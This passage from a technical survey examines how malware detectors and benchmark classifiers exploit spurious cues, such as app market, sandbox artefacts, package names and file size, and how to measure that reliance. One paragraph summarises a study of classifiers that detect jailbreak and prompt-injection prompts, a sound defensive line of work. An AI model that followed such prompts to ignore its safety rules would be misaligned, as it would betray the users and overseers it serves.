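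Malware researchers can often measure a cue more directly than image researchers can. For example, they could rank programs by their number of padding bytes and compare accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. A benign program with the cue is the equivalent of a feeder without a hummingbird, and a detector's false-positive rate on such programs is already a useful score.

### Small groups

The groups most informative about reliance are usually the smallest. In a test set of 500 malicious and 500 benign programs where 90 percent of each class follows the correlation, only 50 malicious programs lack the cue. If detector A catches 35 of them, its accuracy is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 56 to 81 percent. With 1,000 such programs at the same accuracy, the interval would run from 67 to 73 percent. These are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples better than simply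 adding and subtracting about two standard errors. In simulations of clinical models, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that simple 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 91.4 percent of the time when a subgroup had ten cases.

Waterbirds has the same problem. According to *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), the smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has just 13 images, so one more mistake lowers accuracy in that group by almost eight percentage points. A model that gets ten of the 13 right has a confidence interval from 50 to 92 percent. Researchers use the validation set to choose between versions of a model, and the version with the best worst-group accuracy may have scored highest by chance.

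Taking the minimum also biases the result downward. Suppose a model is truly 90 percent accurate in each of four groups, with 50 test cases per group. The lowest of the four measured accuracies will average between 85 and 86 percent, and with eight groups it will average about 84 percent. Worst-group accuracy therefore tends to fall as an evaluator adds cues, even if the model relies on none of them.

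Medical researchers have developed ways to handle this. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes they combine. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tests each subgroup against all the remaining cases and requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. However, a minimum group size may exclude the groups where a shortcut fails, so collecting more cases of the rare kind is better when possible.

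### Low scores with other causes

A detector can have a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy without using the cue at all, although *Out of Spuriousity* calls such a drop a strong indicator of reliance. For example, a detector could be right on 70 percent of malware and 99 percent of benign programs, whether or not they have the cue. Its worst-group accuracy would be 70 percent, the same as A's. Its problem would be that it flags too few programs, which lowering its threshold might fix.

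Comparing groups within a class avoids this mistake. A's accuracy on malware falls by 28 points when the cue is missing, and its accuracy on benign programs falls by 19 points when the cue is present. We would expect both drops if A treats the cue as a sign of malware. If packing only hid the evidence that a detector needs, packed files would be harder to classify in both classes. We can distinguish these explanations using the full set of group accuracies, but not using the minimum alone.

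Rare classes can also lower the score. Waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the Waterbirds training images, and blond people make up about 15 percent of those in CelebA. Lynch and colleagues cite work showing that balancing the classes, without using any information about backgrounds or gender, removes most of the difficulty of both benchmarks. The worst group can also change between evaluations. When *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) gave each group its own decision threshold, the group that most often came last on a related score did so in only 30 to 41 percent of evaluations. If all four groups came last equally often, the figure would be 25 percent.

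Accuracy on a group also depends on the group's makeup. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds without changing the labels or the type of background. This notably lowered worst-group accuracy for most of the existing methods it tested. Malware without a cue may likewise come from families that are unusually hard to detect.

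One way to estimate how much of an accuracy gap comes from the correlation is to train a second model on data without it. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, did this for five image datasets and measured the gap between the best and worst groups on balanced test sets. For one type of network on Waterbirds, the gap was 42 points after training on correlated data and 6 after training on balanced data. For another type on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the cue is the medical center, the gaps were 40 and 28 points. Much of the Camelyon17 gap remained when the center no longer predicted the label, perhaps because tumours are harder to recognize in some centers' images. Removing the correlation only partly explains the smaller gap on Waterbirds, since balancing also raised each minority group from 100 training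 images to 2,500.

Malware researchers can sometimes create the groups themselves. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) describes packing both the malicious and the benign test files with UPX, a common packer, to find out whether models had learned to treat packing as malicious. The packed and unpacked groups contain the same programs, so they cannot differ in malware family or program behavior. But packing also hides some of the evidence, so the direction of the errors matters here too.

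None of these comparisons can reveal a cue that nobody has thought to examine. Researchers had long divided CelebA by hair color and gender before Wang and colleagues found that a network also associated skin color with hair color. A model could be equally accurate for men and women and still fail on blond people with brown skin. Similarly, a malware detector could be equally accurate on packed and unpacked files while relying on fragments of digital certificates.

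## Testing malware detectors on new sources, environments and periods

Changing where the test data come from can expose cues that nobody has thought to examine, because a cue that exists only in the original data stops helping the classifier. Malware researchers can change the app market, the machine the programs run on, or the period when the programs appeared.

The resulting drop in performance is an upper estimate of what the failed cues contributed, because new data usually differ in other ways that make them harder to classify. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of malware from its original source and 70 percent from a new one. If the new malware's greater difficulty alone would have lowered the detection rate by 10 points, the cues contributed only 15 of the 25 points. The drop is no longer an upper estimate if the new malware is easier to recognize, because better performance on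 core features would offset part of the loss. The drop also doesn't measure reliance on cues that work in both sources, such as patient positioning in the chest X-rays.

### Apps from different markets

Arp and colleagues examined AndroZoo, a research archive that then held more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. About 80 percent of the apps came from Google Play. But among apps flagged by at least ten antivirus products, about 70 percent came from Chinese markets. A researcher who samples from the archive without considering the market will therefore tend to get benign apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese markets.

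To see how this affects results, they built two datasets containing the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. One also included 1,000 malicious apps from the Chinese markets Anzhi and AppChina, and the other 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. At least ten antivirus products had flagged each malicious app. They then trained linear models on each dataset, using the features of Drebin and of OPSEQS, a detector based on sequences of instructions in an app's code.

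| | Drebin, Chinese malware | Drebin, Google Play malware | OPSEQS, Chinese malware | OPSEQS, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision (share of alarms that are correct) | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall (share of malware caught) | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |
| F1 score | 0.970 | 0.886 | 0.851 | 0.722 |

When the malicious apps came from Google Play instead of China, recall fell by 11.8 percentage points for Drebin and 14.9 for OPSEQS. Accuracy barely changed because ten of every eleven apps were benign, so a detector that flagged nothing would still have scored 0.909. Scaled to the full datasets, the number of malicious apps Drebin missed rose from 36 to 154. Its false alarms also doubled, from about 32 to 64, although the benign apps were the same.

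The web address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a benign app in Drebin's model. This supports Arp and colleagues' conclusion that the model had learned to tell markets apart. However, they trained a separate model on each dataset, so the experiment compares the difficulty of two tasks and doesn't show what happens when one detector moves between markets. Some of the difference may also be due to the malware, since malicious apps that get into Google Play could be harder to recognize than those in other markets.

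Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, moved detectors between markets. They collected 15,000 benign and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and the same numbers from other markets combined. In one test, they trained detectors on benign apps from one source and malware from the other. Drebin's F1 score was 0.899 when the test apps followed the same split and 0.082 when the sources were swapped, so its precision or its recall was at most about 8 percent in the swapped test. The F1 scores of four other detectors fell from 0.81–0.94 to 0.06–0.08. Swapping the sources makes the market misleading, so it lowers scores more than making the market uninformative would. Still, the scores of a detector that relied mainly on malicious behaviour should not have fallen this far.

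Changing the market also lowered performance when the market could not have predicted the label in the training set. When Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on benign and malicious apps that all came from Google Play, its F1 score was 0.776 on other Google Play apps and 0.265 on apps from other markets. When they trained it on apps from the other markets, its F1 score was 0.658 on those markets and 0.415 on Google Play. These drops must have other causes, such as different kinds of malware or cues that work only within one market. Chow and colleagues recommend taking both classes from the same market and reporting results for each market separately.

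### From the sandbox to users' computers

Behavioural detectors rely on dynamic analysis, and developers usually train them on sandbox traces, which are easy to collect in large numbers. On a user's computer, however, a detector has to classify traces recorded there, because running each program in a sandbox first would take too long. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures how much worse detectors perform after this change of environment.

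Kaya and colleagues used about a million traces that an antivirus company had recorded on Windows computers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The traces came from roughly 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs that the company's earlier checks had failed to classify. For comparison, they collected traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs of a similar age from two commercial sandboxes, one Chinese and one American. They kept only the types of action that all three sources recorded, such as creating files and starting processes. They trained detectors on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones.

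The table shows how much malware the detectors caught at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It covers the simplest of three types of model, which counts pairs of neighbouring items in a trace and did best on users' computers.

| Training traces | Test traces | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese sandbox | Chinese sandbox | 95.0% |
| Chinese sandbox | American sandbox | 70.4% |
| Chinese sandbox | Users' computers | 16.7% |
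| Users' computers | Users' computers | 49.5% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because each one averages the 20 versions of the model that did best on that test. When Kaya and colleagues instead chose versions by their performance in the Chinese sandbox, as a developer without other data would, the detectors caught only 11.2 percent of the malware on users' computers. Choosing by performance in the American sandbox raised this to 13.9 percent. Results from a second sandbox usually predicted performance on users' computers better than results from the training sandbox did, though not for every model.

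The sandboxes produced very uniform data. Kaya and colleagues measured the distance between traces of programs from the browser maker Opera, on a scale where similar traces score near 0 and unrelated ones near 1. The average distance was 0.05 within the Chinese sandbox and 0.69 between users' computers. When traces are this uniform, incidental details of the sandbox can appear in many of them and become useful for training.

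Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 such details that were common in one sandbox's malware traces and rare or absent elsewhere. For example, the name of a Chinese web browser, Sogou Explorer, appeared in the traces of 9 percent of the programs in the Chinese sandbox, and those programs were all malicious. The name appeared in none of the American sandbox's traces. On users' computers, it appeared for 0.2 percent of programs, and those programs were all benign. Spotify's name was a similar cue in the American sandbox. The operators had probably installed these applications to make the sandboxes resemble ordinary computers, and malware that spreads by attaching itself to other programs then infected them. The name of the infected program is a spurious feature, unlike the infection itself, which is a core feature of malware.

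Trace length was another cue, since malware that detects a sandbox may stop early. The sandbox-trained detector gave its highest malware scores to the shortest traces, and in the sandbox this was usually correct. On users' computers, very short traces were no more likely than others to come from malware. There, the detector caught 15 percent of malware with fewer than ten recorded actions, compared with 20 percent of malware overall.

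Kaya and colleagues also compared malware families that probably evade the sandbox with families that probably do not. In the sandbox, the detector caught 89.8 percent of the evasive malware and 83.0 percent of the rest. On users' computers, it caught 20.4 and 23.3 percent, respectively. The second difference is weak evidence because that test included only 49 evasive programs, so three percentage points amount to one or two programs. Kaya and colleagues did not measure the effect of removing trace length or the application names, so we don't know how much of the overall gap these cues explain.

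The fixes they tried helped only a little:

- Giving every malware family equal weight in the sandbox training data lowered the share of malware caught on users' computers from 16.7 to 15.9 percent. Matching the mix of families seen on users' computers raised it to 20.0 percent.
- Training the model to represent two sandboxes' traces of the same program similarly raised it further, to 21.6 percent.
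- For detectors trained on users' computers, less certain labels for disputed programs and a similar pairing of traces raised the figure from 49.5 to 51.8 percent.

Pairing the two sandboxes' traces should reduce reliance on details found in only one of them, but it cannot remove cues that the sandboxes share. For example, neither sandbox triggered the part of the Roblox launcher that starts a game, so a detector trained on their traces would not have learned that this behaviour is benign. Pairing also left some sandbox-specific information in the model's internal representations. A simple classifier could use them to identify which sandbox a trace came from 94 percent of the time before pairing and 74 percent of the time afterwards.

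### Training on earlier programs and testing on later ones

When researchers split a dataset at random, a detector can train on programs newer than those it is tested on. Time-ordered tests avoid this and show whether cues keep working as software changes. But Chow and colleagues found that time ordering alone does not make results comparable.

One study tested five detectors on two Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, both of which follow earlier recommendations for time-ordered tests. It trained each detector on one year between 2014 and 2017 and tested it on the next, using a score that summarizes F1 over the test period. One of the detectors, Drebin, averaged 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent. Both tests covered the same years, so the passage of time alone cannot explain the difference. Nearly all of APIGraph's benign apps came from Google Play, while 82 percent of its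 malware came from VirusShare, a malware archive, so a detector could infer the label from the source. APIGraph also labeled an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus products flagged it, compared with four for Transcendent.

Results also depend on which years are tested. On Transcendent, Drebin scored 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80 in the four successive tests. MalScan, a detector based on which functions in an app call each other, scored 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83. Someone who ran only the last test would conclude that MalScan was better. Chow and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several splits. These were 0.72 and 0.06 for Drebin, and 0.56 and 0.16 for MalScan. With this much variation, results from a single pair of years are poor evidence that a particular cue no longer predicts malware.

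A time-ordered test also needs reliable dates. Attackers can easily alter the date stored in an Android app's code file, and the standard development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. The date an app was first submitted to VirusTotal is not a good substitute. For Google Play malware published in 2023, those dates matched the publication dates no better than randomly assigned later dates did. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date of upload to the market, partly because old malware often reappears. If a detector will scan new uploads, re-uploaded old malware belongs in the test.

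Even with good dates, F1 scores from different datasets may not be comparable. For a dataset covering 2021 to 2023, Chow and colleagues took apps only from Google Play, used upload dates, and counted an app as malware if at least two antivirus products flagged it. Drebin's F1 score was 0.59 with 19,645 malicious apps and 26,946 benign ones, but 0.43 with the same number of malicious apps and 176,805 benign ones. More benign apps produce more false alarms, which lower F1 even if the detector recognizes malware equally well. Kaya and colleagues avoided this problem by using recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

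### Separating the causes of a drop

Performance on new data can fall because spurious cues stop working, the malware itself is different, or the labels are less reliable. Researchers can partly separate these causes by changing one thing at a time.

A useful control is to train a second detector on the new source and test it on the same programs as the first. Islam and Khan (2026) did this in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection*, with two datasets that list the permissions apps request. NATICUSdroid has 29,332 apps and PerMalDroid has 1,168. Using the 85 permissions that the datasets share, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on NATICUSdroid was 97.0 percent accurate on NATICUSdroid but 72.9 percent accurate on PerMalDroid. A random forest trained on PerMalDroid was 91.6 percent accurate on PerMalDroid.

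So about 5 points of the 24-point drop can be explained by PerMalDroid being harder, having noisier labels or offering fewer training examples. The other 19 points reflect what the first model had learned, or failed to learn, from NATICUSdroid. Those 19 points are a tighter upper estimate of the contribution of spurious cues, but they still include the effect of real differences in malware. In a related test without this control, five types of model trained on NATICUSdroid detected only 52 to 60 percent of PerMalDroid's malware, while correctly classifying 86 to 87 percent of its benign apps.

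Islam and Khan looked for the reason by comparing the PerMalDroid malware with the apps in the NATICUSdroid training data. Of the malicious apps that the random forest missed, 59 percent had permissions closer to those of a benign training app than to those of any malicious one, compared with only 6 percent of the malicious apps it caught. The reason may therefore be how much the two classes overlap across datasets, though Islam and Khan do not claim to have found a single cause.

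The results can also depend on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. When models trained on PerMalDroid were tested on NATICUSdroid, their accuracy fell only from 89–90 percent to 85–87 percent. An evaluator who tested only in this direction would have seen little sign of a problem. Using fewer permissions raised accuracy on NATICUSdroid for four of the five types of model, although all five did slightly worse on PerMalDroid. The discarded permissions may have included some whose link to malware was specific to PerMalDroid.

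Researchers can also adjust the old test data to resemble the new. Kaya and colleagues reweighted the malware in their sandbox test to match the mix of families found on users' computers. The share of malware the detector caught fell from 93.2 to 63.2 percent, with no change of environment. Harder malware therefore accounts for about 30 points of the drop from 93.2 to 16.7 percent. The remaining 46 or so points include the effects of the change of environment and of a change in the benign programs. For example, updates to Microsoft's antivirus software were common on users' computers but almost absent from the sandbox data, and the detectors often mistook them for malware.

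The endpoint-trained detector caught 49.5 percent of the malware on users' computers, 33 points more than the sandbox-trained one when tested on the same programs with the same labels. Matching the mix of malware families in training closed only about 3 points of that gap. Most of the rest probably comes from the difference between sandbox and real traces. The gap might have been larger with equal amounts of training data, since the endpoint-trained detector had only about 500 malicious programs to learn from. But malware can behave differently on a real computer, so the gap is not a direct measure of reliance on sandbox artefacts.

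If benign traces change along with malware traces, that also suggests the environment is at least partly responsible. Kaya and colleagues used a tool that rejects traces unlike those in the training data, and set it to reject 10 percent of traces from the original sandbox. It rejected 53 percent of the malware traces from users' computers and 39 percent of the benign ones. In earlier work on how malware changes over time, such tools had mostly rejected malware.

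Researchers can isolate the effect of new malware by taking all their apps from one source. Tran, Said and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification*, using a test set with the same broad categories of malware as the training data but different variants. Classifiers with over 94 percent accuracy on the standard test did up to 45 percent worse on the unseen variants. Spurious cues might still explain the drop, although a change of source cannot. For instance, if all the training examples of one variant shared a code library, a classifier could have learned to recognize the library.

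Noisy labels are harder to isolate, because programs with doubtful labels are often difficult to classify anyway. Kaya and colleagues called a program borderline if between 1 and 19 antivirus products flagged it. These made up 27.7 percent of the test set from users' computers and 15.9 percent of the sandbox test set. Leaving them out raised the endpoint-trained detector's result from 49.5 to 66.9 percent, but some of that gain must come from removing hard cases with correct labels.

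Chow and colleagues saw a similar effect over time. When they rebuilt APIGraph and counted apps as malware after only two detections, one detector scored 0.68 on the last 18 months, compared with 0.84 on the original dataset. Requiring many detections had hidden much of the decline. It is unclear how much of the difference came from wrong labels and how much from malware that was harder to detect.

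Kaya and colleagues checked for label errors more directly by comparing their training labels with more recent ones. The two sets agreed for 97 to 98 percent of programs, so errors that are later corrected are unlikely to explain most of the gap. A few errors can still affect the scores of particular programs. Six of the 19 Roblox programs in the endpoint training data were labelled malware. None of the 29 in the test data were, but the detector gave them an average malware score of 40 percent.

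### Finding features that depend on one dataset

A drop in performance combines the effects of all cues into a single number. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) introduced coefficient retention, a score for individual features, in a study of classifiers that detect malicious prompts. These prompts try to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules or follow an attacker's instructions. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts and trained linear classifiers on the internal activity of language models as they processed each prompt.

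Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could label their samples correctly just by recognizing the dataset. To test for this, Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. The language model Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.912 in this test, compared with 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Across four language models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

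Coefficient retention uses the same procedure but looks at the classifier's weights:

*r*ⱼ = min over datasets *i* of (*w*ⱼ after leaving out dataset *i* / *w*ⱼ with all datasets)

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j*. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when the classifier trains on all the data, and weights of 1.9, 1.8 and 0.3 when it trains without the first, second and third dataset in turn. Its retention is 0.3/2.0 = 0.15, so most of its weight depends on the third dataset. A retention near 1 means that the weight never falls much when a dataset is left out, and a negative retention means that the weight changes sign when at least one of them is left out.

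Fomin calculated retention for features from a sparse autoencoder, which represents a language model's internal activity as many features, only a few of them active at once. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28 percent) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 44 percent for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the threshold. For Llama, it was 14 percent at 0.3 and 56 percent at 0.7.

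Removing all 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the 14 features caused the gap between the two kinds of test. Retention can identify features with unstable weights, but it doesn't measure how much a classifier's performance depends on them.

The score could also work for malware detectors with linear models, such as Drebin. Each app market or malware archive would count as a dataset, and the features would be permissions, API calls and network addresses. If play.google.com had a large negative weight only because one collection paired Google Play's benign apps with malware from elsewhere, leaving out that collection should bring the weight closer to zero.

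But this requires several sources, preferably with both classes in each. Perasso and colleagues took all their malware from one collection, so removing that collection would leave no malware to detect. If every source took its benign apps from Google Play, the address could keep its weight and look like a core feature. Conversely, a permission that only one kind of ransomware needs would have low retention if all examples of that ransomware came from a single archive, even though the permission was relevant to the harm. Retention also tends to fall as the number of sources grows, because it is a minimum.

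Neural networks such as MalConv don't have one weight for each input feature. Fomin dealt with this by training a linear classifier on a network's internal features, but doing the same for a malware detector would describe the new classifier's weights rather than the original network's decisions.

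## How well spurious features predict on their own

A naive baseline is a classifier that researchers restrict to features with no meaningful connection to the task. They train and test it on the same data as the models they are evaluating, then compare its score with the models' scores and with the score from guessing. If the baseline does well on a benchmark, a more sophisticated model could also do well there without solving the task.

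Language researchers have used such baselines for years. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide this. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained models only on the hypotheses in ten datasets, and the models often did significantly better than always choosing the most common label. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues, such as often using the word "sleeping" in hypotheses that contradicted the premise.

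Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained two versions of a language model on SNLI, a large dataset of this kind. One saw only the hypotheses and was 70 percent accurate, while the other saw both sentences and reached 91 percent. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33 percent, so the hypotheses alone were enough for nearly two thirds of the full model's improvement over guessing.

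### A malware detector that reads only package names

Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, built a naive baseline for Android malware, called SIM, and compared it with six published detectors. SIM uses package names, but not the identifier under which Android installs an app. Programmers also group the classes (units of code) inside an app into named packages, so a class called App.OrderBuzz.Cache belongs to the package App.OrderBuzz. SIM works in three steps:

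1. It lists the packages in an app's code and records each name as present or absent.
2. It keeps the 1,000 names that carry the most information about the label in the training data.
3. It trains a support vector machine, a model that looks for a boundary between the two classes.

Tegegn and Rubin gave Drebin the same type of model and number of features as SIM, so the two differ mainly in what their features describe. Of the other five detectors, RevealDroid counts API and system calls, while MamaDroid and MalScan analyse which functions call each other. DetectBERT processes an app's code as text, and InterpretDL turns it into an image.

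The main dataset had 115,558 Google Play apps from AndroZoo, dating from 2011 to 2023, with equal numbers of benign and malicious apps in each year. Tegegn and Rubin kept only one version of each app. They counted an app as benign if no antivirus product flagged it and as malicious if at least five did. They trained the detectors on two years of apps and tested them on the next two, starting from each year between 2011 and 2020, which gave ten train-test splits. For a second dataset, they combined 35,754 malicious apps from VirusShare with the same number of benign AndroZoo apps from the same years, which gave eight more splits.

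On AndroZoo, the detectors' average F1 score ranged from 0.651 to 0.935, depending on which years the apps came from. Drebin did best overall, and SIM's F1 score was only about 5 points lower on average across all the splits. SIM beat all six detectors when the training apps came from 2018 and 2019 and the test apps from 2020 and 2021. However, the standard deviation of F1 scores on that split was 10.6 points, compared with an average standard deviation of 4.6, so SIM's average result is stronger evidence than this single win.

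F1 scores can also make weak classifiers look similar. When half the test apps are malware, a detector that flags every app has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.667. The six detectors averaged less than this on two of the ten AndroZoo splits, although they raised far fewer false alarms. A naive baseline could match their F1 scores on those two splits without having learned much, so a close match is more informative on the splits where the detectors did well.

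When Tegegn and Rubin reduced malware from half of the test apps to 10 percent, the detectors' F1 scores fell by an average of 19.7 points. At the detectors' average error rates on AndroZoo, 89 percent of alarms would be correct if half the apps were malware, but only 48 percent would be correct if one app in ten were malware.

Tegegn and Rubin consider package names meaningless for malware detection because a package's name doesn't have to reflect its code. But apps often include third-party libraries, which tend to keep their original package names. A list of package names therefore partly identifies the code in an app, and some of that code may be relevant to whether the app is harmful. SIM's success shows that easily changed names can predict the label, but not that they do so only by coincidence.

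### App size and the source of the malware

Tegegn and Rubin also measured how well file size alone separates the two classes. They used average precision, which summarizes a ranking of the apps without choosing a single threshold:

average precision = Σₖ (*R*ₖ − *R*ₖ₋₁) × *P*ₖ

Here *P*ₖ and *R*ₖ are the precision and recall when the detector flags every app down to position *k* in the ranking. If four apps are ranked malicious, benign, malicious, benign, recall rises by 0.5 at the first and third positions, where precision is 1 and 2/3. The average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.83. A random ranking of a large balanced dataset would score about 0.5.

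| Average across splits | AndroZoo malware and benign apps | VirusShare malware, AndroZoo benign apps |
|---|---|---|
| Size of benign apps | 17.3 MB | 17.5 MB |
| Size of malicious apps | 14.3 MB | 7.3 MB |
| Average precision using size alone | 51.6% | 72.3% |
| Malware caught by the six detectors | 73.9% | 85.0% |
| Benign apps classified correctly | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| Fall in malware caught from first to second test year | 12.9 points | 2.2 points |

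App size was almost useless on average when both classes came from AndroZoo, but it was a useful cue when they came from different sources. The AndroZoo results changed over time. In the three earliest splits, malicious apps were larger than benign ones on average, and average precision was between 44 and 47 percent. In the split that started in 2016, malicious apps were smaller, and average precision was 62 percent. The VirusShare malware was smaller than the benign apps in every split.

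The detectors also caught more of the VirusShare malware, and their performance declined less over time. Tegegn and Rubin attribute this to features that reveal an app's source, which they think outweighed the effects of changes in malware. The size difference makes this plausible. But as in the experiment with Google Play and Chinese markets, the two datasets contained different malware, so the VirusShare malware may have been easier to recognize. None of these results shows that a detector used app size.

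### Errors that detectors share

If the detectors solved the task in different ways, we might expect them to make different mistakes. Tegegn and Rubin checked this on the AndroZoo split with the lowest recall, where the training apps came from 2014 and 2015. For each pair of detectors, the researchers calculated the Jaccard similarity of their errors, which is the number of apps that both misclassified divided by the number that at least one misclassified. It was 72.9 percent for Drebin and RevealDroid, and substantial for every pair.

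This is far more than chance would produce. On that split, the detectors missed 47.2 percent of malware and wrongly flagged 8.3 percent of benign apps on average. If two detectors with these error rates made their mistakes independently within each class, their errors would have a Jaccard similarity of about 26 percent on a balanced test set.

Tegegn and Rubin conclude that performance depends mainly on the dataset rather than on the features a detector uses. The overlap supports this, but it does not show that the detectors rely on the same spurious cues. The share of malware the detectors caught on this split fell from 74.9 percent in the first test year to 31.1 percent in the second, and new kinds of malware could have evaded all six even if they had all relied on core features. The comparison also left out SIM, so we can't tell from it whether the detectors failed on the same apps as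 the naive baseline.

### Measuring cues in the data

Some measures describe the relationship between a cue and the label without training a classifier at all. The most common is mutual information, which is how much knowing the cue reduces uncertainty about the label:

*I*(*S*; *Y*) = Σ P(*s*, *y*) log₂ [P(*s*, *y*) / (P(*s*) P(*y*))]

Here *S* is the cue, *Y* is the label, and the sum covers every combination of their values. Suppose half of a set of programs are malware, and a mark appears in 90 percent of the malware and 10 percent of the benign programs. The four combinations have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, and each would be 0.25 if the mark and the label were unrelated. The mutual information is 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) = 0.53 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to identify the label with certainty. For the string "QQSV" in Mohammed and Zhang's dataset,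 the mutual information is about 0.31 bits.

Mutual information exaggerates the importance of features with many values. If every program had a unique serial number, the number would identify every label in the dataset but be useless for new programs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, therefore use adjusted mutual information (AMI), which subtracts the value expected by chance:

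AMI = (*I*(*S*; *Y*) − E[*I*]) / (max{*H*(*S*), *H*(*Y*)} − E[*I*])

*H* is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable, and E[*I*] is the average mutual information after randomly shuffling the labels. For the serial numbers, shuffling doesn't change the mutual information, so the AMI is 0.

Wang, Xie and colleagues used this score to look for shortcuts in 19 datasets of encrypted network traffic. Classifiers of this traffic cannot read message contents, so they rely on details such as packet headers and timing. The researchers ranked header fields by AMI, then used their knowledge of network protocols to judge which of the top fields were likely to be spurious. Internet addresses and port numbers ranked highly for all three types of task. In malware datasets, the destination's hardware address and the TCP window size (how much data a computer is ready to receive) also ranked highly.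 The window size varies with network conditions, so it can reveal where researchers recorded the traffic.

Fields strongly associated with the labels did not always matter to a classifier. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested a neural network and a decision tree on ransomware traffic with ten classes. Replacing addresses and ports with zeros reduced the neural network's accuracy from 39.1 to 28.7 percent and the decision tree's from 38.1 to 27.2 percent. Raw timestamps were also strongly associated with the labels in malware datasets, but replacing them with zeros raised the neural network's accuracy to 40.8 percent and lowered the decision tree's only to 35.0 percent. With roughly 500 test samples in each of three runs, the neural network's gain could easily be due to chance.

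The ranking can also miss shortcuts, because two features can be uninformative separately but informative together. Suppose a program is malware if and only if it has exactly one of two marks, and all four combinations are equally common. The two marks together identify the label perfectly, even though each has zero mutual information with it. This is a counterexample to the claim by Wang, Xie and colleagues, who argue that any feature a model exploits must have some mutual information with the label and should therefore appear near the top.

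A naive baseline that predicts poorly can be misleading for the same reason. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives examples from SNLI that a model got wrong from the hypothesis alone but right when it also saw the last noun of the premise. In one case the noun was "camera", which often appeared with smiling children in the training premises, while the hypotheses described a child crying. Using one word this way hardly requires understanding the premise, but a baseline that sees only hypotheses could not reveal the shortcut.

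### Separating unique and shared information

Mutual information also cannot tell whether a cue adds anything to the core features. Partial information decomposition addresses this by dividing the information that the core part *C* and the spurious part *S* provide about the label into four non-negative quantities:

*I*(*Y*; *C*, *S*) = unique(*C*) + unique(*S*) + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either part, while synergistic information is available only from the two together. If a program's code and package names each identify the label perfectly, all the information is redundant. If only the names identify it, the information is unique to the spurious part. The names have 1 bit of mutual information with a balanced label in both cases, but a classifier needs them only in the second. One common definition of unique(*S*) is the smallest value of *I*(*Y*;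 *S* | *C*), the information *S* adds once *C* is known, over all joint distributions that preserve each part's relationship to the label.

*Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2025) uses these quantities to score how spurious a dataset is before anyone trains a model on it. The paper's final score broadly agreed with worst-group accuracy on six benchmarks. The 2024 version used unique(*S*) itself as the score. The table shows some of that version's results for Waterbirds and Dominoes 2.0, an image dataset where the task is to tell cars from trucks and the cue is a handwritten digit above the vehicle.

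| Training data | Unique information in the cue | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, original | 0.167 | 29.8% |
| Waterbirds, equal groups | 0.0001 | 86.6% |
| Dominoes 2.0, original | 0.562 | 79.8% |
| Dominoes 2.0, equal groups | 0.246 | 86.9% |
| Dominoes 2.0, digits blended together | 0.00001 | 85.5% |

Within each dataset, the original version had the highest score and the lowest worst-group accuracy. But the score did not predict which dataset would have lower worst-group accuracy. The original Dominoes 2.0 scored more than three times as high as the original Waterbirds, yet its worst-group accuracy was 50 points higher.

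The score also depends on how much information about the core features the method retains. In Waterbirds, the background has unique information only because the method first sorts the bird and background images into clusters, which loses details that distinguish the birds. Halder and colleagues acknowledged in the 2024 version that small changes to a dataset can greatly affect the estimates, and that someone must first separate the core features from the spurious ones.

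### From opportunity to reliance

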